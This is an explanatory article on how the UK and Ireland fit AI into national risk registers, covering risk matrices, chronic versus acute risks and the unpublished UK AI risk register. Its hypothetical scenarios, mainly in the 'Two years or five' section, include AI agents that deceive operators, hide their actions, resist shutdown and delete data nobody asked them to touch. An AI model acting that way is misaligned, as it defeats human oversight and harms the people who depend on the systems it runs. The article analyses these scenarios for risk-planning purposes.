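# Government AI risk taxonomies and risk registers

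## What taxonomies, registers and risk assessments do

A national risk register is a government's list of the most serious harmful events that might happen to the country, with a judgement of how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Pandemics, floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks are typical entries. The British government has published one since 2008. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Emergency planners, businesses and charities use the published register to decide what to prepare for.

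Artificial intelligence is a recent addition to this work and does not fit it well, because people use the phrase "AI risk" for very different things: biased decisions about welfare claims, criminals using a language model to write malicious software, a slow loss of jobs, and systems that their operators can no longer stop. Some of these are events and others are trends. Some require a person who intends harm, while others can result from a fault. Officials have to decide which of these they mean before they can judge how large the AI risk to a country is, and officials in different places have decided differently.

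### From categories to a list

The work starts with a taxonomy, a set of defined categories for sorting risks. Even in a field with long practice, such as disaster risk reduction, the number of risks listed depends partly on how experts decide where one ends and the next begins. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) maintains a large taxonomy, *The DRR glossary*, with profiles of 282 hazards. Scientists and other experts developed the profiles by consultation. An earlier version had 302 hazards, in eight types.

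The next step is assessment, in which people estimate the likelihood and impact of each item. They need the categories first, because they can only estimate the probability of a defined event. For example, nobody can estimate the chance of a serious AI incident next year until someone defines a serious AI incident. The chance is close to 100% if a chatbot's bad legal advice qualifies, but if only an incident that kills more than a hundred people qualifies, the chance is much smaller and experts will disagree about it.

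A register holds the result in a maintained list that gives every risk a description, a rating, an owner and a response. The owner is the body answerable for the risk. In the British system, departments and other government organisations both own and assess the risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies that build, buy or use AI systems, lists four possible responses: avoiding the risk, limiting it, transferring it to a third party better placed to manage it, or accepting it.

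Risk assessments can also change the categories they depend on. An assessor who finds that one entry covers two quite different events will want to split it. Experience changes the categories too. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that British officials added an entry for cyber attacks on water infrastructure in 2026 after reports of such attacks. But ratings are only as good as the definitions in use at the time, and a precise percentage does not make a vague category clearer.

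### The basic terms

In a national risk register, a risk is a possible future event that would cause harm, described by its likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies chapter 3 methodology* uses "hazard" for accidents and natural events and "threat" for malicious attacks. An AI system that miscalculates drug doses because of a software fault is a hazard, while criminals who use AI to break into a hospital's records are a threat. A system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a goal nobody meant to give it fits neither term well, because no person intends the harm but "accident" does not quite describe it.

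The amount of harm also depends on vulnerability and exposure. In the UN definition on PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, vulnerability means the characteristics that make people, assets or systems more susceptible to a hazard. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) separately defines exposure as the situation of people and assets in places where the hazard can reach them. Suppose the faulty dosing system runs in one clinic, and then every hospital in the country buys it. Exposure rises, though the fault is the same. If the hospitals have also dismissed the pharmacists who used to check the doses, vulnerability has risen too. An assessor who studies only the AI model will miss both changes.

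Likelihood is the probability that a defined event happens within a stated period. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page gives it as the percentage chance that the scenario occurs at least once in that period, so a longer period produces a higher figure. An event with a 10% chance of happening in any one year, independent of earlier years, has a 19% chance of happening at least once in two years and a 41% chance in five. British officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so an AI-assisted attack is given a lower likelihood than an AI malfunction with the same yearly probability.

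Impact is the harm the event would do if it happened, such as deaths, cost or lost services. Likelihood and impact together make up the risk magnitude. When both are numbers, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, so a 10% chance of losing £50 million gives an expected loss of £5 million. Many impacts are hard to treat this way because there is no agreed method for valuing deaths or damage to democracy in pounds.

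Any one kind of event can also turn out mild or terrible, so assessors need a rule about which version to rate. Britain uses the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials explained in internal guidance for the NSRA, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) later published, that without a common rule they might compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. Each entry therefore describes only one outcome from a range. A failure of an AI system might close a hospital's emergency department for an hour or for a month, and the hour is far more likely. An owner who chooses the month for the scenario raises the impact rating and lowers the likelihood rating, even though the underlying risk is the same.

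These assessments assume that a risk is an event. Officials use the term acute risk only for a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, society or security. It doesn't happen at a particular time, so assessors can't estimate its likelihood as defined above. The UK government uses a different method for such risks, and its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) presents findings on 26 of them. The government gives the evolving impact of AI as an example. The chronic category may suit the slow effects of AI on work or trust, but it suits a sudden AI-caused disaster much less well.

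### How a likelihood-impact matrix works

Most organisations compare acute risks with a matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. The toolkit for public bodies shows the simplest kind. A team first estimates the chance of an event. An estimate of 30%, for example, falls in level 3, "possible", which covers 20% to 50%. The team then rates the impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and multiplies the two numbers, so an impact of 4 gives a risk score of 12 out of 25. Other matrices have no scores, only cells that the designers have coloured from green to red beforehand. Levels from different scales can't be compared directly. A 10% chance scores 2 in the toolkit and 4 in the National Risk Register, which covers rarer events.

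The bands make the method quick but discard information. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks (for example, less than 10%). Users can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

A hypothetical example shows both faults. In the toolkit, a likelihood of 5% to 20% is level 2 and a likelihood of 20% to 50% is level 3. The example assumes that impact level 3 covers losses from £10 million to £100 million.

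| Invented risk | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | £95 million | £18.05 million | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| B | 21% | £11 million | £2.31 million | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| C | 6% | £11 million | £0.66 million | 2 × 3 = 6 |

Risk A is almost eight times larger than risk B but ranks below it, and 27 times larger than risk C but gets the same score. This happens because the bands are wide. The top of the level 2 likelihood band is four times its bottom, and the top of the impact band is ten times its bottom, so two risks in that cell can differ by a factor of up to 40.

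Cox also considered a worse case, in which severe events are rare and mild ones common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) illustrates it with a two-by-two grid. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk that is low on both is rated "low", one that is high on both is "high", and a mixture is "medium". If frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, a risk with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so it is rated "low", and the product of the two is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05, so it is rated "medium", but its product is only 0.035. Every "medium" risk is then smaller than every "low" one, and ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the grid. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern wherever people have already worked to make the most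 severe events rare, which is true of much of a national register.

They also looked for the problem in real data on twelve infections that a Canadian patient might have caught from donated blood. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated, at −0.81. Risks within the "low" band ran from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, which supports the criticism that matrices are coarse. But the matrix put the larger risks among the real infections in the higher band, and the researchers got it to misrank risks only by generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but should not let matrices drive them. This is one study of one kind of hazard, with few serious risks in it, so it limits Cox's worry more than it refutes it.

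The debate over risk matrices has continued. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a growing number of scientists, engineers and managers who agree with Cox. An ordinal scale gives the order of its levels but not the distance between them, so level 4 is not necessarily twice level 2, and multiplying two levels gives a number with no fixed meaning. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, accepts many of the limitations but still finds matrices very effective for getting timely results from a workshop.

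Defenders of national registers can add that a matrix is meant for planning, not measurement. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* describes the scenarios as an aid to proportionate planning, not as predictions of what is most likely to happen. Government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of essential services. If a planner needs spare hospital beds for either a pandemic or a chemical attack, ranking the two in the wrong order does little harm.

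This is a good reply for planning. It is weaker when someone uses the grid to decide which risk deserves more money, or to argue that AI now matters more than flooding, because the bands are too coarse for those comparisons. Officials invite that use in the 2026 guide, which presents the common scales as a way to "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions".

### One year of attacks, two sizes of risk

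Finer bands would fix some of this. Cox also objects that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings because they have to interpret the inputs, and finer bands would not change that. With AI, users often have to start by interpreting the name of the risk.

In a hypothetical country, there are 40 damaging cyber attacks in one year. The attackers used AI at some step in 30 of them, and those 30 cost £300 million. Only 4 of the 30 would have failed without AI, and those 4 cost £20 million. Two officials report the year's losses from "AI-enabled attacks". One counts every attack that used AI and reports £300 million. The other counts only the attacks that needed AI and reports £20 million. The first figure is 15 times the second, but both are correct because the officials define "AI-enabled" differently.

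On a matrix with the impact bands supposed above, £20 million falls in level 3 and £300 million in the level above. A reader could not spot the problem from the likelihood axis, because at least one such attack in the year is close to certain whether they occur at a rate of 30 a year or 4.

A police force that wants to know how often its investigators will meet AI tools needs the larger figure, which forensic evidence can often supply. As attackers adopt AI for routine chores such as translating an email, that figure climbs towards 40 attacks out of 40, even if the attacks do no more harm than before. A minister who is considering limits on AI models wants to know what AI changed. The smaller figure comes closer to measuring that, but it leaves out attacks that AI made worse without making them possible. Suppose the other 26 attacks, which cost £280 million, would have cost £210 million without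 AI. Then AI added £70 million to the cost of those attacks and £20 million through the 4 attacks that depended on it, or £90 million in all. Nobody can observe that total directly, so someone has to estimate what the attackers would have done with older tools.

A similar gap opens with "loss of control", where rival definitions differ over how severe and lasting the situation must be.

### Counting the same loss twice

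Suppose the 10 attacks in the invented country that involved no AI cost £60 million, which brings the year's losses to £360 million. The register already has an entry for cyber attacks. The government now adds an entry for AI, with a different owner, and both owners claim the attacks that fall under both entries.

| Definition in the AI entry | Cyber entry | AI entry | Sum of the two | Actual losses |
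|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was used | £360 million | £300 million | £660 million | £360 million |
| AI was necessary | £360 million | £20 million | £380 million | £360 million |

Under the broad definition the register overstates the damage by more than four fifths.

Governments seldom add up the risks in their registers, and the international standard on risk assessment techniques, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists the inability to aggregate risks as a limit of risk matrices. Double counting still causes problems when nobody calculates a total. Two departments can each ask for money to prevent the same £300 million of losses, and both can report the saving if a new defence works. Each may also assume that the other is dealing with the attacks that both entries cover, so that neither does.

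One way to avoid double counting is to assign each loss to only one entry. If the 30 attacks go under AI, the cyber entry falls to £60 million and the cyber threat appears to have dropped sharply, even though attackers are as active as before. If the attacks stay under cyber, the AI entry may look empty. Another way is to record AI as a factor that raises the likelihood or impact of a risk already in the register, with no separate losses for AI. This also avoids double counting, but it spreads AI risks across the register, so no single owner sees all of them.

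British practice mixes these approaches. In a written answer of February 2026, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the government told Parliament that AI was in the National Risk Register as a chronic risk, in the chronic risks analysis, and in a separate AI risk register. In the July 2026 guide, officials also say that AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, and they require risk owners to show how chronic risks worsen acute ones. An AI-assisted attack could therefore belong in several documents. The UK government's *Health security risk assessment HSRA 2025 edition* (2025) also contains some risks that align with those in the national register. Such overlap is harmless as long as everyone knows that the risks are the same.

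### "Nobody can agree": the view from Ireland

On 10 June 2025, Ciarán Seoighe, deputy chief executive of the state funding body Research Ireland, told the Irish parliament's new Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence that nobody could agree on what risks they were facing. Seoighe had seen an attempt at agreement first-hand. The Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety* identifies him as the Irish representative on the 32-person international body that advised on a major report about AI risks.

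The rest of the hearing tended to support him. The Irish Times' *Impact of AI on Ireland's energy demands* (2025) covers the electricity that data centres consume and the dominance of large technology companies, both slow pressures. Susan Leavy, also of Research Ireland, said that the use of AI by malicious actors to influence elections kept her awake at night, but noted that nobody had yet shown that AI-generated content on social media had influenced one. In one hearing, Research Ireland had raised a resource problem, a concentration of economic power and a deliberate threat. A register would need to define each separately, and a matrix built for acute events could rate only the deliberate threat.

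After further hearings through November, the committee published an interim report with 85 recommendations. One was to develop a national AI risk register, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The committee also wanted a national AI Office to lead a co-ordinated approach across government. The government set up that office in the summer of 2026. Its task is to co-ordinate enforcement of the European Union's AI Act in Ireland and promote AI adoption, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

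## AI in the UK's National Risk Register

The UK already has part of what the Irish committee asked for. The government rates national risks by a common method and has named AI in the National Risk Register since 2023. But the register gives no likelihood or impact rating for AI, because officials class AI as a chronic risk and put only acute risks on the register's matrix.

### From the classified assessment to the public register

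For each risk, the government department with day-to-day responsibility writes the reasonable worst-case scenario, collects evidence and estimates the likelihood and impact. Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts then review each risk, as the Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The experts supply missing information, point out where the evidence is uncertain and help to resolve inconsistent scores. The government shares the finished NSRA only internally and with the local partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for emergencies in each area.

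Officials then prepare a public version, which can lag well behind events. The Cabinet Office finished its full assessment, which used 25,000 pieces of data, in autumn 2022, at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. The public register based on that assessment came out in August 2023. Officials have since moved to what they call a dynamic process, in which they can revise any risk when the evidence changes. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) contained the first of these revisions.

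The public version also has less detail. Officials group the most sensitive risks by theme and plot only the average score of each group. In the 2026 guide, the UK government says it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas. Readers therefore cannot rule out an AI scenario in the classified assessment.

In both versions, officials aim to represent the range of dangers the country faces, not to list every one, and they include a risk only if it would do substantial harm at a national level. The 2025 edition had 89 risks in nine themes, including terrorism, cyber attacks, accidents and disease. None was named as an AI incident. The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, or 95 in all.

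### The scales

Officials score every acute risk separately for likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5, so a risk can have a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. The table gives both scales, with deaths and economic cost as examples of impact.

| Score | Likelihood: chance in the period | Impact: label | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
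| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one below it. The top band starts at only 25% because the register mostly covers rare events. The 2025 edition describes a chance of 5% to 25% as "highly unlikely", a term from the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to put probabilities into words. The 2026 guide calls the same band "high" when discussing a pandemic. A reader who sees only the labels could think that the risk had changed. Both labels are defensible, since a 20% chance of a catastrophe is low in everyday speech but high for a national register.

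The impact score covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international order. In 2025 officials scored each dimension from 0 to 5 and combined the results, but did not publish the formula. The 2026 guide states that the most severe consequences drive the overall score.

The choice of formula would greatly affect the scores of some AI risks. Suppose a forged recording of a party leader causes a bitter dispute over an election result. An assessor might score the effect on public behaviour at 4 and the other six dimensions at 0. A simple average would be about 0.6, which is below the bottom of the impact scale. Taking the highest score instead would give the event a 4, the same as major flooding.

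Officials also rate their confidence in each score and show the range of uncertainty with lines extending from the dot on the risk's own chart. AI's unpredictability is not by itself a reason to leave it off the matrix, because the method already allows for low-confidence scores.

### How officials estimate the chance of an attack

For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate likelihood from data (such as records of past floods), modelling and expert analysis. Officials assess malicious risks differently because attackers choose their targets and change their methods. They judge the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three judgements into one percentage.

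AI can affect the capability, vulnerability and intent that assessors consider for a malicious risk. It raises capability when it automates part of an attack or lets people with little skill carry one out. It raises vulnerability when it finds weaknesses in old software faster than the owners can fix them. Its effect on intent is less direct, but people who wanted to attack a water company and thought it too difficult may reconsider. Assessors can therefore record AI's effect on a malicious risk under these three factors. The method is less helpful for assessing unintended harm from an AI system.

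### A chronic risk since 2023

The government last included chronic risks in the National Risk Register in 2020. It then removed them from the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and later from the public register. When the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) named AI as a chronic risk, officials were already setting up a separate process for such risks. In the foreword, the minister wrote that technologies such as AI were bringing opportunities but also "a number of risks". Telecoms Tech News, a trade publication, found the AI listing concerning and quoted Arun Kumar of the software company ManageEngine, who wanted the register to prepare for AI as "an agent of chaos".

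The 2025 National Risk Register says that advances in AI have implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". It gives two examples, both slow to develop: an increase in harmful misinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handles AI badly. It recognises that AI could also contribute to sudden emergencies but does not describe one.

A subject can appear as both a chronic and an acute risk. Animal disease is on the chronic list, and outbreaks of African swine fever and foot and mouth disease have separate entries on the acute risk matrix. Climate change is also on the chronic list, and floods, heatwaves and wildfires are listed as acute risks. The government could therefore keep AI on the chronic list and still add an acute AI scenario.

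The analysis of chronic risks was still classified when the 2025 register came out. The government published it in July 2025 as the Chronic Risks Analysis. The 2026 guide still lists AI as a chronic risk.

### What the Chronic Risks Analysis covers

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed a new method for analysing chronic risks, which they argue are too systemic and enduring for the usual estimates of probability and impact to work well. Their staff reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how each risk might affect others. The 26 risks fall into seven themes. One risk, the use of end-to-end encryption, has no entry because its analysis is still under review.

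The AI entry is four pages long and concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government describes current harms and weaknesses, including biased decisions, corrupted training data, and disputes over privacy and copyright. It also explains how criminals can use AI for fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. On jobs, it warns that income tax receipts will fall if automation leaves fewer people in work.

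Officials write that AI-enabled disinformation could increase distrust of government and the media, especially among people who have lost their jobs. They also write that easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers. For the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs AI will displace and worry that an arms race between countries could make it harder to reach agreement on misuse.

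A diagram links AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, including organised crime and the dominance of large technology companies. The other two, cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, are acute and involve deliberate harm. AI could make cyber attacks more sophisticated, and someone might use frontier AI to design a biological weapon.

The entry does not mention loss of control or discuss what would happen if an essential service came to depend on an AI system that then failed. Officials warn in the opening definition that AI is advancing faster than safety measures, but they do not describe an accident that might result. These are large omissions for an entry about frontier AI, because they include most of the ways a model could cause a disaster without a criminal or hostile state behind it.

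The entry also goes out of date quickly. Citing a 2023 government review, officials write that the computing power used to train AI models is doubling every three to four months, which would mean it grows 8- to 16-fold each year. They call the analysis a snapshot and plan to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

Officials give no likelihood, impact score or other measure of magnitude for AI or the other chronic risks, so nobody can use the analysis to decide whether AI is a larger danger to the country than antimicrobial resistance or flooding. The analysis is more useful for exercises. Officials suggest that an organisation pick several chronic risks, write a scenario that combines them, and follow it from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. In their example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe, and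 firms cannot hire enough people to defend themselves.

The decision not to score chronic risks has a reasonable basis, since a harm such as a gradual loss of trust has no start date. But officials could still estimate the size of such risks, for example by giving a range for the number of jobs lost by a certain year or for the yearly cost of AI-assisted fraud. The argument does not apply to a sudden event caused by AI, which officials could define and score like any other acute risk.

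### The cyber risks added in 2026

The government published the latest register on 14 July 2026. It includes seven new risks, according to the Cabinet Office's press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. Among them are cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, which the Cabinet Office linked to AI rapidly becoming more sophisticated and widespread. Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, said that AI offered criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks.

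Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the three scenarios, all of which could happen without AI. In one, attackers break into one or more shared data centres and steal customer records or intellectual property. Operators could need weeks to recover and years to restore the information. In another, destructive software leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems, and recovery takes several months. In the third, an attack on the police compromises investigations and prosecutions and cuts officers off from intelligence.

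The magazine gives all three risks a likelihood of 5% to 25% over two years and a moderate impact, meaning up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. The matrix in the 2026 guide puts cyber attacks on infrastructure in the same cell, as a single group. Officials plot grouped risks at their average, so the three identical ratings could be the group's average rather than separate judgements.

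Averaging impact scores can hide a very severe risk. Suppose a group contains four attacks that would cost £30 million, £30 million, £300 million and £30 billion. Their scores on the economic scale are 2, 2, 3 and 5, and the average score is 3, which stands for hundreds of millions of pounds. But the average cost is about £7.6 billion, which would score 4. The Record, a cyber security news site, has pointed out that the register rates the impact of cyber attacks on infrastructure, as a group, as moderate, but rates a failure of the national electricity system, which a cyber attack could cause, as catastrophic.

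The bands also make it hard to see whether AI has changed anything. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported a moderate impact for cyber attacks on infrastructure in the 2023 edition, and the group was in the same cell of the matrix in 2025 and 2026. AI may still have made a difference, because the likelihood of an attack could quadruple from 6% to 24% and still score 4. Officials can also respond to new evidence by rewriting a scenario instead of changing its score, as they did in 2025 for cyber attacks on health care and transport.

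Two other additions are relevant to AI. One is interference in democracy, which includes deterioration of the online information space. The other is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, caused by a fault rather than an attack. In the 2026 guide, officials link this risk to advances in technology and AI that have made people reliant on vulnerable systems. They rate its likelihood at 5% to 25% and its impact as significant. The magazine reports much wider ranges, from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact, which probably reflect the uncertainty around the score. This entry would be the closest match for a faulty AI system that brought down communications or payments across the country.

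### What risk owners must show

AI can affect the acute ratings because risk owners must show, at every update of the NSRA or the register, how chronic risks such as AI worsen acute ones. The owner of the water scenario, for instance, would have to consider whether AI helps an attacker get into the control systems. If they decided AI had raised the likelihood from 8% to 12%, the assessment would use the higher figure, but the published score would still be 4.

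This rule sensibly puts the question to people who know the sector, but it has two weaknesses. First, owners must consider chronic risks as the Chronic Risks Analysis describes them, and its AI entry omits loss of control and the failure of AI systems in essential services. Owners could still raise these subjects, but they have no official description to work from. Second, the rule applies only to risks already in the register, so if AI creates a new kind of emergency, it will have no owner to provide the evidence.

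### Known hazards and common consequences

Supporters of the present arrangement can argue that AI mostly makes familiar dangers worse, and the evidence on cyber attacks supports them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that helps organisations defend their computer systems, dealt with 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. According to Computer Weekly, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in a lecture that three-quarters of the attacks on such infrastructure over the past year could be traced to hostile states. The NCSC expects that attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses by 2028.

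In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warns of AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. The main remedy, repairing or replacing old systems, would be worthwhile even if the attackers had no AI. A separate AI entry would add little here and could cause the double counting described earlier. The forecast also falls within the two-year period that officials use for malicious risks, so the existing cyber entries should be able to take account of it.

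Planning for common consequences, described earlier, would also help in some AI emergencies. A town without drinking water needs tankers and bottled water whether the cause is a burst main, an attack by a hostile state or an AI system that misread its sensors. The government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams to deal with such consequences, so building a second set for emergencies caused by AI would be wasteful.

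The COVID-19 pandemic showed the limits of this kind of planning. Before 2023, officials based the pandemic scenario on influenza, assuming that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with plans for other diseases that spread easily through breathing. After COVID-19, ministers accepted that the country had been less prepared than it should have been, and officials widened their approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. Much of a plan for one cause will usually help with another, but the parts that don't carry over may be the ones needed to stop the harm from spreading.

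Something similar could happen with AI. Planners preparing for an IT outage assume that the fault will stay where it is while engineers repair it. An AI agent with network access might keep acting during the repair, and the engineers might need the developer's help to shut it down. Tankers and generators would still be useful, but officials would also need to know whom to call at the company and what authority the government had to order a shutdown. The 2025 register lists the capabilities needed to respond to each acute risk but not to chronic risks, because the government deals with those through policy changes rather than emergency response.

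The case for the present arrangement is therefore strong for AI-assisted cyber attacks and fairly strong for relief after any disaster, but weak for emergencies in which responders first have to bring an AI system under control.

### The missing total

This arrangement can also let small changes to many risks go unnoticed. Each risk owner considers how AI affects one risk, and the government has published no figure for AI's combined effect on all the risks.

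Suppose eight independent risks each have a 10% chance of happening, and AI raises each chance to 12%. Each risk still has a likelihood score of 4, so the matrix does not change. But the expected number of emergencies rises by a fifth, from 0.8 to 0.96, and the chance of at least one rises from 57% to 64%. The real position could be worse, because the risks would not be independent. One new model, available to everyone, could raise all eight at the same time, and the emergency services might then have to deal with several emergencies at once.

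A total would also affect spending. Suppose a programme to test new AI models before release costs £50 million and reduces expected losses by £10 million on each of the eight risks. The country would gain £80 million, but each risk owner would see a benefit of only £10 million, so none would pay for the programme alone, and it would look worthwhile only if someone added up the benefits.

Adding up eight rough guesses would give a very rough total, and combining harms as different as lost police records and contaminated water would require officials to put prices on things that have no price. But a range would be enough for many decisions, and the evidence from risk owners is a good starting point, as long as they all use the same definition of an AI-enabled attack.

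### Two years or five

An incident caused by an autonomous AI system would be difficult to place in the register. Suppose a company gives an AI agent control of part of the electricity network, and the agent causes a long power cut while pursuing a target its designers set carelessly. Nobody meant to cause harm, so the five-year assessment period for non-malicious risks seems to apply. But if the agent chose its actions, hid them from its operators and worked around their attempts to stop it, the incident looks more like an attack, for which the period is two years.

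The decision can change the score. If the chance of such an incident is 2% every year, the chance is just under 4% over two years, which scores 3, and 9.6% over five years, which scores 4. The score changes in the same way for any scenario with a constant yearly chance between about 1.0% and 2.5%, and the experts might well disagree about whether the yearly chance of an AI incident is above or below that range.

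Officials assess malicious threats over two years, rather than the five used for other risks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. AI also changes quickly, so the same reasoning would favour two years for an autonomous AI incident, even though no one intends it. But a two-year estimate could miss most of the danger. Suppose the yearly chance of an incident starts at 0.5% and doubles each year as companies give AI agents more to do. The chance of an incident is then 1.5% over the first two years and nearly 15% over all five. An assessor who assumed the chance would stay at 0.5% a year would get about 2.5% for the five years, so the longer period helps only if the assessor can forecast how AI will develop.

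The dynamic process reduces the problem because officials no longer have to wait years to correct an estimate. But a government may need several years to train response teams or pass a law on emergency shutdowns, so a correction in the fourth year would come too late. The simplest solution would be to publish both a two-year and a five-year figure for any scenario in which an AI system acts without a person's intent.

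Officials would also need to replace intent in their method for assessing attacks. They could ask how often a system pursues harmful actions in tests, and keep the existing questions about capability and vulnerability. Cases that combine human malice with unintended AI behaviour would remain difficult. For example, a criminal might tell an AI agent to steal a hospital's records, and the agent might also delete them, which the criminal never wanted. The theft is clearly malicious, but most of the harm to patients could come from the deletion.

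In February 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the government kept all the risks under review and that the separate AI risk register held by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already contained such scenarios. He did not promise that the next edition would include them.

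## The UK's unpublished AI Risk Register

The register that Jarvis mentioned has existed since 2023, but the government has not published it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from short written answers to MPs and peers. In a September 2024 answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the minister Feryal Clark said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023. This team of policymakers and AI experts identifies, assesses and prepares for AI risks, and maintains the register.

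### The promise of 2024

DSIT described its plans for the register in February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a public consultation. It promised a targeted consultation that year on a register for the whole economy, to make sure the register captured the full range of AI risks. Regulators, government departments and outside groups would all be able to use it as "a single source of truth".

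Britain particularly needed such a list because it has no general AI regulator. The medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, for example, and the energy regulator with AI in power networks. A chatbot that gives advice on both debt and medication could fall to two regulators or to none. Officials hoped the register would expose such gaps. They also asked several regulators to publish their own analyses of AI risks by 30 April 2024. A regulator without access to the register would have to choose its own risk categories.

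MPs soon asked to see the register. In a reply on Parallel Parliament, the department said that it had an initial register, with a likelihood and an impact for each risk, and that it would begin a call for evidence on those risks from spring 2024. In March an MP asked how many risks the register contained. The minister, Saqib Bhatti, did not give a number, but he confirmed in his answer on Parallel Parliament that the department had committed to publishing the register, starting in the spring.

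Labour won the general election that July. In December a member of the House of Lords asked whether the new government would introduce the register its predecessor had announced. Lord Vallance replied for the government that the register already existed. According to Parallel Parliament, he added that ministers were "considering how best to engage the wider public on our understanding of AI risks". He did not mention the call for evidence or repeat the promise to publish. The government had thus replaced a specific commitment with a vaguer one, which a speech or a short report would satisfy.

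### What the answers disclose

Jarvis gave the fullest description of the register on 25 February 2026, in an answer on Parallel Parliament. He said it covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" to the UK, including risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. In 2024, ministers listed the same areas except defence. Officials may have added defence risks since then or may only have worded the answer more fully.

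He confirmed that the register includes loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This is the most important detail ministers have disclosed, because the published assessments contain so little on the subject. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* named five of the seven risks the government added to the National Risk Register in July 2026, and loss of control was not among the five.

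Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, gave two answers on 5 March 2026, both available on Parallel Parliament, that added nothing about the register. When asked about the government's assessment of the risks from advanced AI, he described a general approach. He answered a question about whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate by referring to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. He did not describe a method or give a likelihood in either answer.

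AISI probably supplies some of the evidence for the register. An answer of 27 March on Parallel Parliament describes AISI's research into whether AI could evade human control and how prone models are to misaligned actions, which conflict with what people intend. AISI shares its findings with departments to help them protect critical infrastructure. The House of Lords Library noted in a briefing for a January 2026 debate that the Central AI Risk Function works with AISI to reduce AI risks, including loss of control.

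AISI has also had its own risk assessment team. AISI's job advertisement for an *AI Risk Analysis Lead* lists a quarterly product on emerging risks, including their impact and likelihood, as one of the team's main tasks. Ministers did not say in their answers whether those estimates go into the register, or what happens if the two teams disagree.

Most of the register's design is still unknown.

| Part of the register | What ministers have disclosed | What they have not |
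|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Four broad areas, and loss-of-control scenarios | The categories and the number of risks |
| Test for inclusion | Factors that officials consider, such as model capabilities | How likely or harmful a risk must be |
| Ratings | Each risk has a likelihood and an impact | The scales, the time period and the ratings |
| Owners | The central team identifies owners across government | Which body owns which risk |
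| Link to the NSRA | The register is separate from the National Risk Register | Whether an entry or rating in one affects the other |

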